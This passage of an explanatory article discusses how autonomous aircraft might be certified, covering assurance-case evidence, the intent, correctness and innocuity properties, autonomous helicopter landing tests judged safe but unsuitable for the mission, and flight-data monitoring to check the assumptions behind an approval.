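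Rowanhill and colleagues say that the case needs 51 pieces of evidence, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The evidence includes 11 proofs or other pieces of mathematics, eight analyses of what goes into the simulations, six expert reviews and five sets of simulation results. One item is a set of STPA tables, so the argument uses the hazard analysis directly.

This is a plausible but incomplete route to approval. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour. Because the result for criterion 14.3.3 is partial, the applicant also has to find other evidence for any hazard outside the filter's constraints, such as flying into a storm.

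Their argument concerns safety constraints, not whether the filtered aircraft completes its mission. An assurance case for the balance would need claims about both. For the blood aircraft, it might include these:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements state when the aircraft may use its fuel reserve | Hazard analysis and approval by the authority |
| The monitor keeps the aircraft out of closed airspace when a safe turn is available | Proof and software tests |
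| The policy stays under its violation cap in every scenario | Simulation, with a bound for each scenario |
| The same policy delivers on at least 90% of suitable days | The same simulations and flight tests |

### Does the argument cover everything?

Specialists working with NASA and the FAA developed three overarching properties that an applicant can use to organise evidence for unusual technology. Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete. Correctness means that the system behaves as described in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond that description does no unacceptable harm.

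To show intent, the applicant for the blood aircraft would have to defend how it balances fuel against delay. A policy that follows a bad ranking of the two could satisfy correctness without satisfying intent.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried the properties on a much simpler system at the University of Stuttgart. The system identifies the lights plugged into an aircraft computer from their electrical behaviour. Its possible uses include cabin lighting, where a failure matters little, and emergency lighting, which requires the highest level of assurance.

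One neural network identified the colour of each light and made no mistakes on its training and validation data. But when the researchers connected motors or left sockets empty, it identified every motor and empty socket as a light, usually with complete confidence. A second network that detects unfamiliar inputs caught these cases but missed an unfamiliar type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one.

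When Luettig and colleagues wrote out the argument, they found several claims they couldn't fully support. They had no accepted way to show that they had listed every relevant operating condition, no measure of when the test data were sufficient, and no proof that they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

These gaps would probably be harder to close on an aircraft that chooses its own route, because a flight involves weather, traffic, terrain and people, whereas a light has a few properties that engineers can measure in a laboratory. The study shows which parts of such an argument a reviewer should question, but it doesn't show that an applicant can't make one.

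### Passing the contract and failing the mission

Flight tests can reveal that the written requirements were wrong. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, describes a UH-1 helicopter that scanned the ground with a laser, chose its own landing site and landed while a safety pilot watched. Aurora Flight Sciences had built the helicopter's decision software for a US Navy research programme.

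Costello and colleagues examined the flights afterwards as if the flights had been a normal military test programme. In the first stage of such a programme, testers check whether a system meets its contract, and in the second, whether it suits the job.

The contract required a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres and another 10 metres between the circle and any obstacle. The slope had to be below 3 degrees, although the helicopter could land on slopes of up to 6 degrees. The software also had to spot an 18-inch case on the ground and abandon a landing if something moved into the site. Testers checked the latter by driving a golf cart into the site. In six flights between December 2017 and January 2018, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings and met every requirement tested.

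In April and May 2018, it joined a Marine Corps exercise in the California desert, where Marines chose the landing areas. It made 46 more autonomous landings, including one in dust so thick that the safety pilot could not have seen the ground. But the software treated small shrubs and tumbleweeds as obstacles. On the first flight, it found an acceptable site in only two of four areas, though the pilot thought a crew could have landed. It also avoided sandbags that Marines had laid out to mark the landing spot. On a flight carrying water, the pilot had to land by hand because the software rejected a usable site.

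Costello and colleagues reported that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe, but they judged it unsuitable for the mission, largely because its safety margin ruled out too many usable sites. Senior naval officers who approve helicopter pilots agreed unanimously that it was not ready to make a pilot's decisions. The verdict is a little harsh, because Aurora had built the software as a demonstration and not for service.

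The margin looked harmless at the first stage because the testers had chosen sites that suited it. Counting violations would not have revealed the problem at either stage. Applicants could find such problems earlier by letting future users choose some of the test conditions.

The software also stopped searching once it found a site that met its limits, even if a better one was nearby. Costello and colleagues recommend adding a cost function so that the software compares acceptable sites. That would probably help, but the designers would then have to decide how to weigh, for example, distance from obstacles against distance from the people waiting for supplies.

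Even 79 safe landings are weak evidence about rare accidents. If the sites were typical, those landings show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.7% of landings would be unsafe. The flights were much better evidence about usefulness, since a few days in the desert were enough to expose the problem.

Costello and colleagues propose certifying such a system by defining what it must never do, using the checks that pilots already make before landing in an unfamiliar place. In this form of run-time assurance, the software could choose freely within those limits and would return to a known behaviour when it reached one. The desert flights show that the people who set the limits must also test them against the mission.

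### What to record in service

Approval rests on assumptions about weather, traffic and the policy's behaviour, and records from real flights can show whether those assumptions were right. In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list the loss of flight data as a hazard. They would record the inputs and outputs of the neural network and the run-time assurance system, and whether the assurance system was active. Engineers would also have to check that the computer had time to save the data in each control cycle.

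Rowanhill and colleagues treat the recorder as the only part of their design that is not safety-critical. That is reasonable for a single flight, because the aircraft can fly safely without the recorder. But if an authority has approved the aircraft on condition that the operator monitors it, missing data would weaken the case for letting it keep flying.

Waiting for accidents would take far too long, so the operator needs to track events that happen more often. Suppose the blood aircraft's approval assumes that the monitor takes over once every 1,000 flight hours. The operator would then expect five takeovers in the first 5,000 hours. If the assumed rate were correct, twelve or more would occur in only about one in 180 such periods, so the authority would have good reason to investigate. If takeovers are twice as common as expected and the monitor fails in the same proportion of them, the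 accident rate also doubles.

Engineers can also use the records to test the policy's predictions. If the policy estimates a 1% chance of landing below the fuel reserve on each of 2,000 flights, about 20 flights should land below it. Forty would be strong evidence that the policy underestimates the risk. Engineers would need to make this comparison separately for each type of weather, since an overestimate on calm days could cancel out an underestimate on stormy ones.

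Yi's proposed record of alternatives would be more useful if it included the estimated risk of each option and the limit that decided the choice. An investigator could then tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong assessment of the storm or from a bad priority applied to a correct one.

Flight records show too much risk more easily than too much caution, because they show what happened when the blood aircraft crossed a storm but not whether it could have made a delivery when it stayed on the ground. The operator could simulate the days it stayed on the ground, using the recorded weather and the routes the policy rejected. If nearly all the simulated flights ended in a safe delivery, the operator would have grounds to ask the authority for a looser limit.
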